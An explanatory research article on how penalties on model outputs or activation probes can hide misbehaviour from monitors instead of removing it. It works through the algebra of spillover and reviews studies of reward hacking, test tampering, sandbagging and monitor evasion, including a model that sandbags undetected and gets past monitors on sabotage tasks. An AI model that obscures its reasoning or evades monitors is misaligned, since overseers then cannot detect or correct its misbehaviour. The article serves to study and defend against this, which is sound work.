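# Penalties on outputs and on activation probes: when training hides misbehaviour instead of removing it

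## Reasoning traces, activation probes and penalties in training

Developers train a large language model partly by having a grader score its text, then updating its weights to make high-scoring text more likely. If the model misbehaves, say by lying to a user or tampering with the tests that grade its code, the natural remedy is a penalty that lowers the score whenever a detector finds the misbehaviour. Training can reduce this penalty by making the model behave better or by making the same misbehaviour harder to detect. Researchers call the second outcome obfuscation. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

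In March 2025 Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that penalising "bad thoughts" in a model's reasoning trace, the text it writes before its final answer, could hide the thoughts without removing the misbehaviour. Two responses followed. One was to grade only the final output, and the other was to read the model's internal activations instead of the text.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) restates the finding and reports that the company put no direct optimisation pressure on the two models' traces. Penalising answers or activations instead is not obviously safe. A penalty computed from the answer alone might still change the trace, an effect known as spillover, and a penalty computed from activations might train the model to evade the detector.

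### From trace to answer

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it. A reasoning model writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before its answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's account of how it built such a model, describes a simple way to separate the two. DeepSeek used a template with instructions to put the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another. OpenAI's gpt-oss models use separate "channels" for the trace, tool calls and the text the user sees. The division is only a matter of formatting, since the same weights produce both the trace and the answer. The answer depends on the trace because the trace is by then part of the text the model is continuing.

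DeepSeek's training pipeline combined rewards that depended only on the output with others that depended on the reasoning trace. Its helpfulness score covered only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the underlying reasoning, while its harmlessness score covered both the trace and the summary. DeepSeek also rewarded the share of words in the trace that were in the target language, because the model had been mixing English and Chinese. An output-only penalty is computed from the final answer without using the trace, so only the helpfulness score could include one. The claim "we grade only outputs" has to hold for every component of the reward, because a single component that grades the trace puts direct pressure on it.

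### How scores change probabilities

DeepSeek trained with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question the model wrote 16 complete texts, a grader gave each a reward *r*, and the algorithm turned the rewards into "advantages" by comparing each text with its group:

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose a group has four texts, all with correct answers worth 1 point, and one loses its point because the answer shows signs of cheating. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with mean 0.75 and standard deviation 0.43. The three clean texts each get an advantage of about +0.58, and the penalised one gets −1.73. GRPO, like other policy-gradient methods, then makes each text more or less probable in proportion to its advantage (the "policy" is the model that generates the texts). As *FIPO* (2026) points out, GRPO gives every token in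 a text the same advantage, whatever that token contributed to the result, so the advantage a text gets for its answer also applies to the tokens of the reasoning trace before it.

The reward for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first version of the model, was based on the correctness of the final answer and a check on the format. During training, accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the reasoning traces grew much longer although no grader judged their content.

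A policy gradient will push a model towards any text that scores well, including odd text that a flawed grader overrates. The usual brake is a KL penalty, a cost for moving the model's distribution of texts away from that of a reference model, typically the model as it stood before this stage of training. The quantity to maximise becomes

J = R − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the model in training, π_ref the reference, and KL the average, over texts that the current model writes, of the logarithm of how much more probable each text has become. A text that is now ten times as probable as it was under the reference costs about 2.3β. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the main reason for the penalty: it keeps the model near the kind of text on which the grader is accurate. How well it does so depends on β. DeepSeek set β at 0.001, which makes a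 tenfold shift nearly free against a reward of 1, and replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so that the anchor moved too.

GRPO is an on-policy method: the model learns from texts that it has itself just written. If one of its samples happens to contain a new way to score well, honest or otherwise, the next update makes it more common. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, learns from a fixed collection of pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected text for the same prompt. Its loss for one pair is

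−log σ(β · (Δ_preferred − Δ_rejected))

where Δ is the logarithm of how much more probable a text has become relative to the reference, and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the start both Δs are zero and the loss is 0.69. It falls as the preferred text gains on the rejected one. The method comes out of the same KL-penalised objective, so β again sets the price of drifting away from the reference.

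Papers differ on whether to call DPO "off-policy". *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) classes it as "offline", because its data come from a fixed set, and reserves "off-policy" for data that another model generates. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) calls DPO off-policy, and we follow that usage here. Under either name, the model writes nothing new during DPO training, so it has little chance to discover a trick that the preference pairs don't already contain.

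### Reading activations with a probe

As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activations. In both gpt-oss models that list has 2,880 entries per token at each layer. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes such a list and estimates whether some property, for instance deception, is present. The simplest kind is linear. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold:

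z(h) = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b, and the probe flags the text if z(h) > 0

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights, and *b* a constant that sets the threshold. To fit a probe, researchers collect texts labelled honest or deceptive, run them through the model, record the activations at a chosen layer, and find the *w* and *b* that best separate the two groups. Because a text has many tokens, they also need a rule for combining the probe's readings for each token. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard linear probe as an average over tokens, while *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, uses the highest-scoring token.

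Probes were first used only to observe models. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compared them to thermometers and said that measuring must never influence the model. Monitoring still meets this condition. Google DeepMind, for example, runs probes in user-facing versions of Gemini to catch people seeking help with cyberattacks. These probes need little extra compute because the model has to compute its activations anyway. Training against a probe breaks the condition, because the probe's output is then used to change the model.

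A probe's quality depends on its true positive rate, the share of bad cases it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of good cases it flags by mistake. Suppose four deceptive answers have probe scores of 2.1, 1.4, 0.5 and −0.6, and five honest ones have scores of 0.9, −0.3, −1.0, −1.5 and −2.2. With a threshold of 0, the probe flags three of the four deceptive answers (75%) and one of the five honest ones (20%). Raising the threshold to 1 lowers the false positive rate to 0% but also lowers the true positive rate to 50%.

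AUROC, often shortened to AUC, sums up performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In the example, a lie can be paired with an honest answer in 4 × 5 = 20 ways. The lie scores higher in 17 of these pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85.

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most deception when few false positives are allowed. Zhang and colleagues report a deception probe with an AUROC of 0.979 that catches 56.8% of cases at a false positive rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%. Cundy and Gleave cite earlier probes, with AUROCs of up to 0.99, that caught between 95% and 99% of deceptive answers at a 1% false positive rate. The two results come from very different test sets, but they show that detectors with nearly identical AUROCs are not interchangeable. Strict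 false positive rates matter in practice because, as *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes, a detector that over-predicts deception penalises honest behaviour. If the detector is used in training, the model learns from those mistaken penalties.

### Where a detector enters training

Training can use the output of a probe, or any other detector, in three ways: as a label on preference data, as a term in the loss, or as a number added to the reward.

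A detector that supplies labels helps decide which text in a pair counts as preferred. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, had a model write five replies to each prompt, labelled the reply with the lowest toxicity score from the probe as preferred and the one with the highest as rejected, and passed the pairs to DPO. A detector can also influence labels less visibly. Cundy and Gleave point out that giving human labellers a "deception alarm" to prompt a closer look has the same structure, because the alarm affects which answers they prefer. Detector-influenced labels can also be used without DPO. Cundy and Gleave used them to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which texts labellers will prefer, and then ran GRPO against it.

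A detector in the loss acts more directly. Wehner and Fritz also tried this, adding a probe term to the ordinary objective of predicting the next token:

L = L_text + λ · p(h)

where *p(h)* is the probability of toxicity that the probe assigns to the activations and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Both the probe and the layers beneath it are differentiable functions, so the training software can work out, for every weight in the model, which small change would lower the probe's reading. This is what researchers mean by gradients passing through the probe. Wehner and Fritz kept a frozen probe, one whose own weights stay fixed while the model changes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares frozen probes with continuously updated ones, which the researchers refit to the model's current activations after each step. Their penalty for a token is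 max(0, 1 + z), so it reaches zero once the score is at or below −1, and a KL term holds the model's behaviour on harmless requests close to the original.

The last place to put the probe's score is the reward, for example as the task score minus λ times the probe's score. The score then arrives only after the text is finished. Rafailov and colleagues note that the objective is not differentiable because choosing a token is a discrete step, so developers use reinforcement learning to optimise it. The score can make a whole sampled text more or less likely, but it doesn't specify which activations to change. The effect also depends on which model's activations the probe reads. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, rewarded a model for correcting its own factual errors, and computed the reward by running the finished text through the original model, not the one in training.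 A change in how the trained model encoded a false claim could therefore affect the probe's score only if it changed the text.

### Telling improvement from obfuscation

A penalty has worked only if the misbehaviour falls. If the misbehaviour continues but the sign of it disappears, the penalty has caused obfuscation. The sign may be a sentence in the reasoning trace or a high score on a probe.

The number of answers a probe flags is not enough to tell whether training has removed the lies or hidden them from the probe. Suppose 40 of a model's 100 answers are lies, and the probe flags 30 of those lies and nothing else. After training, it flags only 3 lies. If 4 lies remain, the model has become far more honest and the probe still catches 75% of them. If all 40 remain, the model is as dishonest as before and the probe's catch rate has fallen to 7.5%.

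An experiment therefore needs to measure the behaviour with something other than the detector used in training. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* uses separate benchmarks. One scores how harmful a model's answers to harmful requests are, and another checks whether a model under pressure contradicts its stated belief. Wehner and Fritz used a text classifier to measure the toxicity of the model's output.

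Detection needs separate checks because a probe can stop working for more than one reason. The model may have learned to write different text that still shows the misbehaviour but scores low (text-level evasion), or it may have changed how it encodes the property, so that the old probe misclassifies the same text (representation drift). Wehner and Fritz tested three sets of probes after training: the ones they had trained against, held-out probes not used in training, and probes retrained from scratch on the finished model. If the original probe fails and a retrained one succeeds, the activations still carry the information and a monitor can recover it, but only with new, correctly labelled examples.

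## How a penalty on the output changes the reasoning: the mathematics

Whether an output-only penalty can change the reasoning trace is partly a matter of algebra. Given a prompt *x*, a reasoning model first draws a trace *z* and then, with that trace in view, an output *y*. The probability of the whole text is therefore a product:

π(z, y | x) = π(z | x) · π(y | x, z)

Suppose the grader sees only the output and gives it a reward R(y). Training tries to raise J, the average reward over the texts that the model writes. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the gradient (the direction in which to move the weights to raise J fastest) has two terms:

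∇J = E[R(y) · ∇log π(z | x)] + E[R(y) · ∇log π(y | x, z)]

Here E is an average over sampled texts, and ∇log π(z | x) is the change in the weights that makes the trace *z* more probable. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) write the update the same way in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, with one sum over traces and another over answers. The same factor, the reward of the answer minus a baseline, multiplies both sums.

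R doesn't depend on *z*, yet it multiplies the trace term. Averaging over all the outputs that might follow a given trace shows what it does there:

trace term = E[R̄(z) · ∇log π(z | x)], where R̄(z) is the average reward of the outputs that follow z

Training in effect grades each trace by how well outputs tend to score after it, and the model learns to write more of the traces with good grades. The baseline doesn't change this. A lemma in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that subtracting any quantity that doesn't depend on the trace leaves the gradient unchanged, so only differences between the traces' grades affect what the model learns.

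Reasoning models learn to reason through the trace term, so a developer can't just delete it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from several AI developers and institutes, compare traces to activations because nobody supervises either directly and training shapes both only through the answers they lead to. They conclude that a trace may contain things that outputs are rewarded for not showing, such as an intent to misbehave. Under the gradient, however, such a trace keeps its probability only if the outputs that follow it score as well as those that follow other traces.

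### Selection and carry-over

Spillover can happen in two ways. Selection comes from the trace term and makes traces that tend to precede penalised outputs less likely. Carry-over comes from the output term. Because the same weights generate both the trace and the output, a habit the model learns for its outputs can also appear in its traces.

Korbak and colleagues warned about carry-over in 2025. Training outputs to look good to a preference model could put pressure on the trace, they wrote, if the two texts partly share the weights that generate them, as is common in Transformers, the architecture behind most language models. We can write the effect down. After an update of size η on an output with advantage A, the log-probability of some other trace z′, for a prompt x′, changes by roughly

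η · A · ⟨∇log π(z′ | x′), ∇log π(y | x, z)⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is positive when the change in the weights that makes the output more likely also makes the trace more likely. If a penalised output and a trace both contain a plan to hard-code the expected test results, the same weights probably help to produce both, so penalising the output also makes the trace rarer. The algebra doesn't determine the size of the effect, or even its sign, in a given case.

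A toy model shows how far carry-over could go. It expresses the chance of mentioning a hack in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so that 50% is 0. One adjustable number is added to the log-odds of a mention in both traces and outputs, and a second is added in outputs only. Traces and outputs both start at 50%. A penalty on mentions in the output lowers the two numbers equally fast. By the time the outputs reach log-odds of −4, with a mention in 1.8% of cases, the shared number has fallen by 2 and only 12% of traces mention the hack. This drop in the traces comes entirely from carry-over through the shared number. It would happen even if a mention in the trace had no bearing on what the output contained, in which case selection would have no effect.

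Neither route requires anyone to grade a trace. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, recommends that developers avoid training the trace for purposes other than producing better outputs and actions. An output-only penalty arguably complies, because all the training pressure it puts on the trace comes from trying to improve the output. Spillover can therefore occur even when developers follow the recommendation. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) cites Drori and colleagues (2025) among the studies in which pressure from a monitor made traces less revealing.

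Korbak and colleagues also describe how reasoning traces can affect the reward before any gradient is computed. If human raters see the traces, this may influence which outputs they prefer, and a reward model trained on those preferences will pass the influence on even though it receives only outputs.

### A worked example of selection

Take a coding model that sometimes tampers with the tests. Half of its traces are explicit, meaning that they spell out the plan, and half are inexplicit. The output shows the penalised property in 80% of cases after an explicit trace and in 30% after an inexplicit one. The penalty is 1 and there is no other reward. Then

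R̄(explicit) = −0.8, R̄(inexplicit) = −0.3, overall average = −0.55

A(explicit) = −0.8 + 0.55 = −0.25

A(inexplicit) = −0.3 + 0.55 = +0.25

Explicit reasoning becomes less common even though nobody grades it. An explicit trace gets an advantage of +0.55 if the output after it is clean and −0.45 if the output is penalised, so the downward pressure is visible only in the average, which is −0.25. GRPO would also divide by the standard deviation, about 0.5 here, which would double both advantages. Yan and Hewitt, who trained models with a similar method, left this division out.

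If a single log-odds number controls the share *p* of explicit traces, the slope of the average reward with respect to that number is p(1 − p) times the difference in average reward between explicit traces and the rest. At the start, this is 0.25 × (−0.5) = −0.125. With a step size of 1, the share falls to 47% after one update and to 10% after about 26, and it keeps falling with further updates.

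That calculation omits the output term. If the 80% and 30% probabilities each have their own log-odds parameter, their starting slopes are −0.08 and −0.105, so in this model the traces change fastest at first. But the output term also weakens the selection against explicit traces. Once explicit traces are no more likely than inexplicit ones to precede a penalised output, the difference in reward is zero and selection stops. How much explicit reasoning the model loses depends on whether the traces or the outputs change sooner.

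Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, use a general formula that separates which traces a model writes from what output follows each one. In the example it reads

share of penalised outputs = p · 0.8 + (1 − p) · 0.3

Dropping every explicit trace would lower this figure from 55% to 30%. To get below 30%, the model has to change what it writes after a trace.

### Adding a task reward

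Real training also rewards success. Suppose an explicit trace raises the chance of success, worth 1 point, by an amount *g*, and let λ be the size of the penalty. The difference in average reward between explicit and inexplicit traces is now

g − λ · (0.8 − 0.3)

With λ = 1, explicit reasoning persists only if the gain *g* exceeds 0.5. If explicit reasoning raises the success rate from 60% to 90%, it still becomes less common, because the gain of 0.3 is smaller than the penalty of 0.5. If it raises the success rate from 30% to 95%, it becomes more common, because the gain is 0.65. To keep explicit reasoning when the gain is 0.3, a developer would have to set λ below 0.6.

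Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks on which a model needs to think out loud from tasks on which it merely tends to. The value of *g* is large for the first kind and close to zero for the second, where even a small penalty outweighs it. The most dangerous tasks probably need long reasoning, which is somewhat reassuring, but the relevant *g* is the one for the revealing part of the trace. A model may need a page of working to find a flaw in a test suite without needing to write that exploiting the flaw is cheating. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that even on hard tasks, the trace might contain only benign-looking reasoning.

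### Adding a KL penalty

A KL penalty slows the decline and gives it an end point. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the distribution that maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence:

π*(text) = π_ref(text) · exp(R / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Apply this to the traces alone, with the output behaviour fixed at 80% and 30% and no task reward. The two kinds of trace were equally likely under the reference, so π_ref cancels and the share of explicit traces becomes

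e^(−0.8/β) / (e^(−0.8/β) + e^(−0.3/β)) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.5/β))

For β = 0.5, the share of explicit traces is about 27%, and for β = 0.1 it is about 0.7%. A task gain of 0.3 would reduce the 0.5 in the exponent to 0.2, which would raise the share at β = 0.1 to 12%. DeepSeek used β = 0.001, which makes the exponent 500 and the share practically zero. A real run may stop well short of these limits. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) restates the formula and adds that GRPO and similar algorithms optimise objectives that only approximate the one behind it.

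The fixed output behaviour makes the figures too pessimistic. An ordinary KL penalty covers the whole text, so the model can also change what follows each trace. In that case the weight of each kind of trace is the average of e^(R/β) over the outputs that used to follow it. At β = 0.1, the factor for a penalised output is e^(−10), or almost nothing, which gives

explicit: 0.2 · 1 + 0.8 · e^(−10) ≈ 0.2

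inexplicit: 0.7 · 1 + 0.3 · e^(−10) ≈ 0.7

The explicit share is then 0.2 / 0.9, or 22%, compared with 0.7% in the earlier calculation. (At β = 0.5 it is 29% instead of 27%.) Lowering β further barely changes the share, because 22% of the reference model's texts with clean outputs have explicit traces. In the Bayesian reading of the formula, training with a small β amounts to keeping only those clean-output texts. Explicit reasoning still falls by more than half, and the model's outputs now almost never show the penalised property.

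Something else follows from the formula. All traces that end in the same output get the same reward, so the factor exp(R/β) cancels when we ask which traces precede that output:

π*(z | y) = π_ref(z | y)

At this optimum, the penalty makes some outputs rarer, but it doesn't make the trace before any given output less revealing. Any obfuscation must have another cause, such as training that stops before the optimum, carry-over that distorts the traces during training, or a grader that misses some of the misbehaviour.

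### When the decline is harmless

A drop in explicit traces does no harm if the misbehaviour has gone too. The 80% and 30% in the example measure only what the grader sees in the output, so we can't use them to determine whether it has. At least three situations are consistent with these figures. In all three, an explicit trace leads to misbehaviour 80% of the time, and that misbehaviour is always visible in the output, but the situations differ in what happens after an inexplicit trace. The table shows the result in each when the share of explicit traces falls from 50% to 0.7% and the output behaviour stays fixed.

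| After an inexplicit trace | Texts with misbehaviour | Share of these with an explicit trace |
|---|---|---|
| The work is honest, and the grader wrongly flags 30% of it | 40% → 0.5% | 100% → 100% |
| The model misbehaves 30% of the time, always visibly | 55% → 30% | 73% → 2% |
| The model misbehaves 80% of the time, and 30% of outputs show it | 80% → 80% | 50% → 0.7% |

When the inexplicit traces precede honest work, the decline is entirely a gain. The traces are inexplicit because the model has stopped planning to tamper, and a monitor that reads traces still catches the few cases left. When they precede hidden misbehaviour, the result is entirely obfuscation. In the middle row, misbehaviour nearly halves, but the number of cases that a trace monitor would miss doubles, from 15 to 30 in every 100 texts.

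If the output behaviour can change as well, with β = 0.1, the honest and always-visible cases both end with almost no misbehaviour, because the grader flags every instance and training removes those outputs. In the hidden case, misbehaviour falls only from 80% to 56%, and almost none of the remaining misbehaviour follows an explicit trace. Whether the outcome at the optimum is harmless therefore depends on how much of the misbehaviour the output grader can detect.

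Anwar and colleagues name two ways in which a trace can become more informative. In "revelation", the model behaves as before but its trace now exposes the strategy. In "replacement", the model's reasoning and behaviour both change. Obfuscation is the reverse of revelation, because the behaviour stays the same while the trace stops exposing the strategy. A harmless decline in explicit traces is a kind of replacement, because the model drops both the plan and the act.

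In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues started with a model they had trained to evade a trace monitor. In 86.3% of cases the model hacked, writing code that passed the tests it had seen but failed held-out ones, and the monitor caught 1.4% of these hacks. They then trained the model to make its traces more informative about its outputs. After this training the monitor caught 37.4% of hacks, but the hacking rate also fell to 26.6%, and the share of solutions that passed the held-out tests rose from 11.2% to 48.6%.

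### Withholding the penalty from the trace

If the trace term causes selection, an obvious remedy is to keep the penalty out of it. Split the reward into a task reward and a penalty, compute an advantage for each (A_task and A_pen, the latter positive when the output incurs more penalty than average), and use

trace tokens: A_task

output tokens: A_task − λ · A_pen

This is easy to implement. *Know When to Stop* (2026) lists several methods that already assign credit more finely than standard GRPO. *Latent Thought Credit* (2026) gives thought positions and answer positions different advantages, and *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) sets the advantage of some reasoning tokens to zero to cut needless deliberation. Anwar and colleagues go further and apply one gradient only to trace tokens and another only to output tokens. The developer needs a reward with separable parts and a reliable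 marker of where the trace ends, and the extra computation is negligible.

In the worked example, the advantages of −0.25 and +0.25 both become zero, so explicit reasoning can persist with any task gain above zero, rather than above 0.5. Carry-over is not reduced, because the penalty still changes the shared weights through the output tokens. In the toy model of carry-over, the share of traces that mention the hack would still fall from 50% to 12%.

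The task reward can also keep changing the traces, and it can cause a harmless decline in explicit plans to tamper. Suppose these plans used to earn reward because the tampering worked. If the penalty teaches the model not to carry them out, they stop earning reward and become less common.

Withholding the penalty from the trace slows learning. For small steps, each parameter contributes the square of its slope to the initial improvement. In the example, the squares are 0.0156 for the share of explicit traces and 0.0064 and 0.0110 for the two output probabilities. The remedy removes the first of these, which is 47% of the total. It also means the penalty can no longer teach the model to plan honestly, only to write a clean output after whatever it has planned.

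Outputs may then stop matching the traces that precede them. If a model learns to plan tampering without carrying it out, a trace monitor will raise false alarms. If it learns to tamper without leaving any sign in the output, the trace may still reveal the tampering, as the remedy intends. This lasts only as long as the model needs the plan and writes it down. A mismatch can occur even when the trace receives the full advantage. In one of Yan and Hewitt's tasks, the prompt set a word limit and the reward favoured outputs that broke it. The trained models wrote up to three times the limit, even though they reasoned mainly about staying within it in their traces.

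One way to limit this is to penalise the model for changing which outputs follow a given trace. Anwar and colleagues use such a penalty, partly to keep the model from developing a private code between its traces and its outputs. But their decomposition shows that a developer can't apply this penalty at full strength and also withhold the output penalty from the trace. Neither the mix of traces nor the behaviour after each trace could then change, so the share of penalised outputs would stay at 55%.

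### Separate weights for reasoning and answer

Carry-over needs shared weights, so the other remedy is to stop sharing them. One model with weights φ writes the trace, another with weights ψ reads it and writes the output, and each has its own gradient:

for φ: E[R(y) · ∇log π_φ(z | x)]

for ψ: E[R(y) · ∇log π_ψ(y | x, z)]

An update to ψ does not change φ, so the inner product that measured carry-over is zero. Selection is as strong as before, because the reward in the gradient for φ still includes the penalty, and explicit traces still get −0.25. Using separate weights therefore does not remove the need to withhold the penalty from φ. With both remedies, φ receives only the task reward, and the penalty affects the reasoning model only indirectly, by changing which traces lead to success.

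The best-known version of this idea is "shoggoth and face", from Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at the AI Futures Project. The shoggoth does the reasoning, and the face turns it into an answer that users see. Pressure to look good applies to the face, and developers do no alignment training on the shoggoth's reasoning trace. On the forum LessWrong, the alignment researcher Abram Demski compared the arrangement to a canary in a coal mine. Developers hope that the system won't learn to deceive, and they leave the trace alone so that they might notice if it does.

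Running two models takes extra memory for the second set of weights and extra compute to read the trace again, because the answer model (the face) can't reuse activations produced by different weights. Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had this overhead in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, where two models took turns writing one response and every new token had to go through both. A small face would reduce the overhead, and one participant in the LessWrong discussion expected that a fairly weak model would be enough. A developer could also freeze one base model and train two small sets of add-on weights, one for each role. This would save memory, but the trace would still have to be read twice.

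Accuracy may also fall, because the answer model has to work from reasoning that it didn't write. In a related experiment, Jiao and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with ordinary GRPO, then had it alternate reasoning steps with the version of itself from before that training. The pair kept 94.3% of the trained model's solo score, counting a problem as solved if any of four attempts succeeded. Training the two to write together raised this to 99.8%. Handing over a finished trace once is a different and probably easier task than alternating at every step, so these results give only a rough idea of how much accuracy would fall.

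A more basic objection, raised in Demski's discussion, is that training may reward the trace for thoughts that help a deceptive face, even if nobody trains the trace to deceive. In the notation above, φ is trained on the task reward, so if a misleading answer can fool the task grader, traces that help to mislead will score well. This pressure favours open planning, so the trace could stay readable while the system gets better at deception. According to the objection, if developers later discard the face and align the shoggoth itself, that training might remove some of this skill and hide the rest.

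Demski thought the idea was excellent as a scientific experiment but doubted it as a safety method for deployed systems. He reasoned that a trace exposing deception would be most useful to developers if they could use it to train the deception away, yet the method works only if they don't. They can discard a deceptive model instead, but companies have a strong financial incentive to explain the finding away.

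## What has been observed when only outputs are graded

Drori and colleagues (2025), whom Yan and Hewitt cite, report that training against a monitor that sees only outputs can still obscure the trace. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) gives an example in which a penalty for mentioning cheating in the output can suppress mentions of it in the trace while the model goes on cheating. According to Anwar and colleagues, Hadida and colleagues (2026) found that obfuscation learned from output supervision can carry over to unseen tasks.

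Beyond these reports, there is little direct evidence on output penalties. Several other studies measure traces before and after reinforcement learning, but the training rewards right answers and doesn't penalise visible misbehaviour. These studies are still useful because an output-only penalty is normally added to a task reward, and we need to know how the task reward alone affects the trace.

### Traces after training on correct answers

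Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that heavy outcome-based training might no longer favour legible reasoning, because humans don't write or rate most of the text involved. Measurements so far have given mixed results.

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with rewards for accuracy and format only. Their main test plants a hint in the prompt, and a second model, the monitor, judges from the trace whether the hint influenced the answer. The score is the share of influenced answers the monitor flags (its true positive rate) times the share of uninfluenced answers it clears (its true negative rate), so a monitor that flags 70% and clears 80% would score 0.56. The table gives the average changes for both models, by the kind of problem they trained on.

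| Training data | Largest gain, steps 0–300 | Further change, steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All four domains | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |

The early column somewhat overstates the results, because it uses the best checkpoint from the first 300 steps, and the highest score is partly luck. The averages also hide losses. Training Qwen3-4B on science lowered its score slightly on science questions and much more on code and on a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

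Training conditions unrelated to the grader also affected the average score. Xiong and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, using the same kind of output-only reward in every run. Raising the limit on response length from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens cut the average score from 0.36 to 0.29, although the model became slightly more accurate. Training on hard problems gave a score of 0.21, compared with 0.39 for easy ones.

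It's less clear what a rising score means. In these models, gains in the score were associated with more attention to the prompt, and higher scores with less attention from the answer to the reasoning. Xiong and colleagues warn of a "false sense of monitorability", in which the trace mentions the hint but doesn't determine the answer. They tested for this by changing the conclusion of a reasoning draft and checking whether the answer changed to match. The results agreed well with the hint test on most tasks for Qwen3-4B, but agreement varied more outside mathematics for the smaller model.

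Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, looked directly at whether the answer depends on the trace. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 reasoning tasks with a reward computed from the answer alone, and took two measurements before and after:

- **Causal importance:** they cut the trace short at each token, forced an answer, and measured how far the probability of the original answer moved. If it barely moves, the model had in effect settled on its answer before writing the trace.
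- **Sufficiency:** they deleted the answer from the trace and asked a verifier model to work it out, once with the question and once without. If the two guesses agree, the trace is enough to determine the answer.

Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. By the end, causal importance was below 0.1, close to none, on 18 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks with smaller improvements, they tended to fall substantially.

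This isn't obfuscation in the sense used here, because the model had no misbehaviour to hide. Yu and colleagues also trained the model to answer without any reasoning, and it did about as well or better on the tasks where both measures had ended low, so the trace had stopped mattering there. But these are also the tasks on which even a small output penalty could remove revealing reasoning. The problem seems fixable, at least at this scale. A small amount of supervised training on good traces beforehand raised both measures, and so did adding the measures to the reward, with no loss of accuracy.

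Models that reason about images show a similar mismatch between their reasoning traces and their answers. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) used a judge model to check whether the trace's conclusion matched the final answer. As reinforcement learning went on, accuracy rose and the two matched less often. Adding misleading captions to the training data made the models more robust but did not stop this drift. Rewarding consistency restored the match, but when combined with the misleading captions, it risked making training collapse into shortcuts. Such a mismatch would mislead a trace monitor even if the model had never been penalised for an incriminating output.

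Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B with a penalty on the length of its reasoning trace. The reward depended directly on the trace's length, though not its content, so this wasn't output-only grading. A judge gave each trace a combined rating from 0 to 4 for how completely it covered the reasoning and how easily a person could follow it. After 200 steps, the average rating had fallen from 3.794 to 3.480 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 3.869 to 3.628 on competition mathematics.

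In these results, outcome training can make the monitorability of traces rise, fall, or rise and then fall, depending on the tasks and the length of training. A decline after training with an output penalty is therefore weak evidence that the penalty caused it.

### What developers report

In September 2026 OpenAI wrote, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that its automated graders do not see the trace during reinforcement learning. OpenAI also publishes monitorability results for individual models in their system cards, going as far back as o3, and has released datasets and code so that other developers can run the same tests.

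OpenAI reports in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship, that monitorability has fallen relative to GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra is better at controlling its own trace and less likely to put incriminating information in it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card on a "substantial decrease", with lower scores at most output lengths. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sandbag undetected and sometimes got past them on sabotage tasks. Monitorability also fell in OpenAI's standard evaluations, where Astra was not pushed in this way, according to system card passages quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*.

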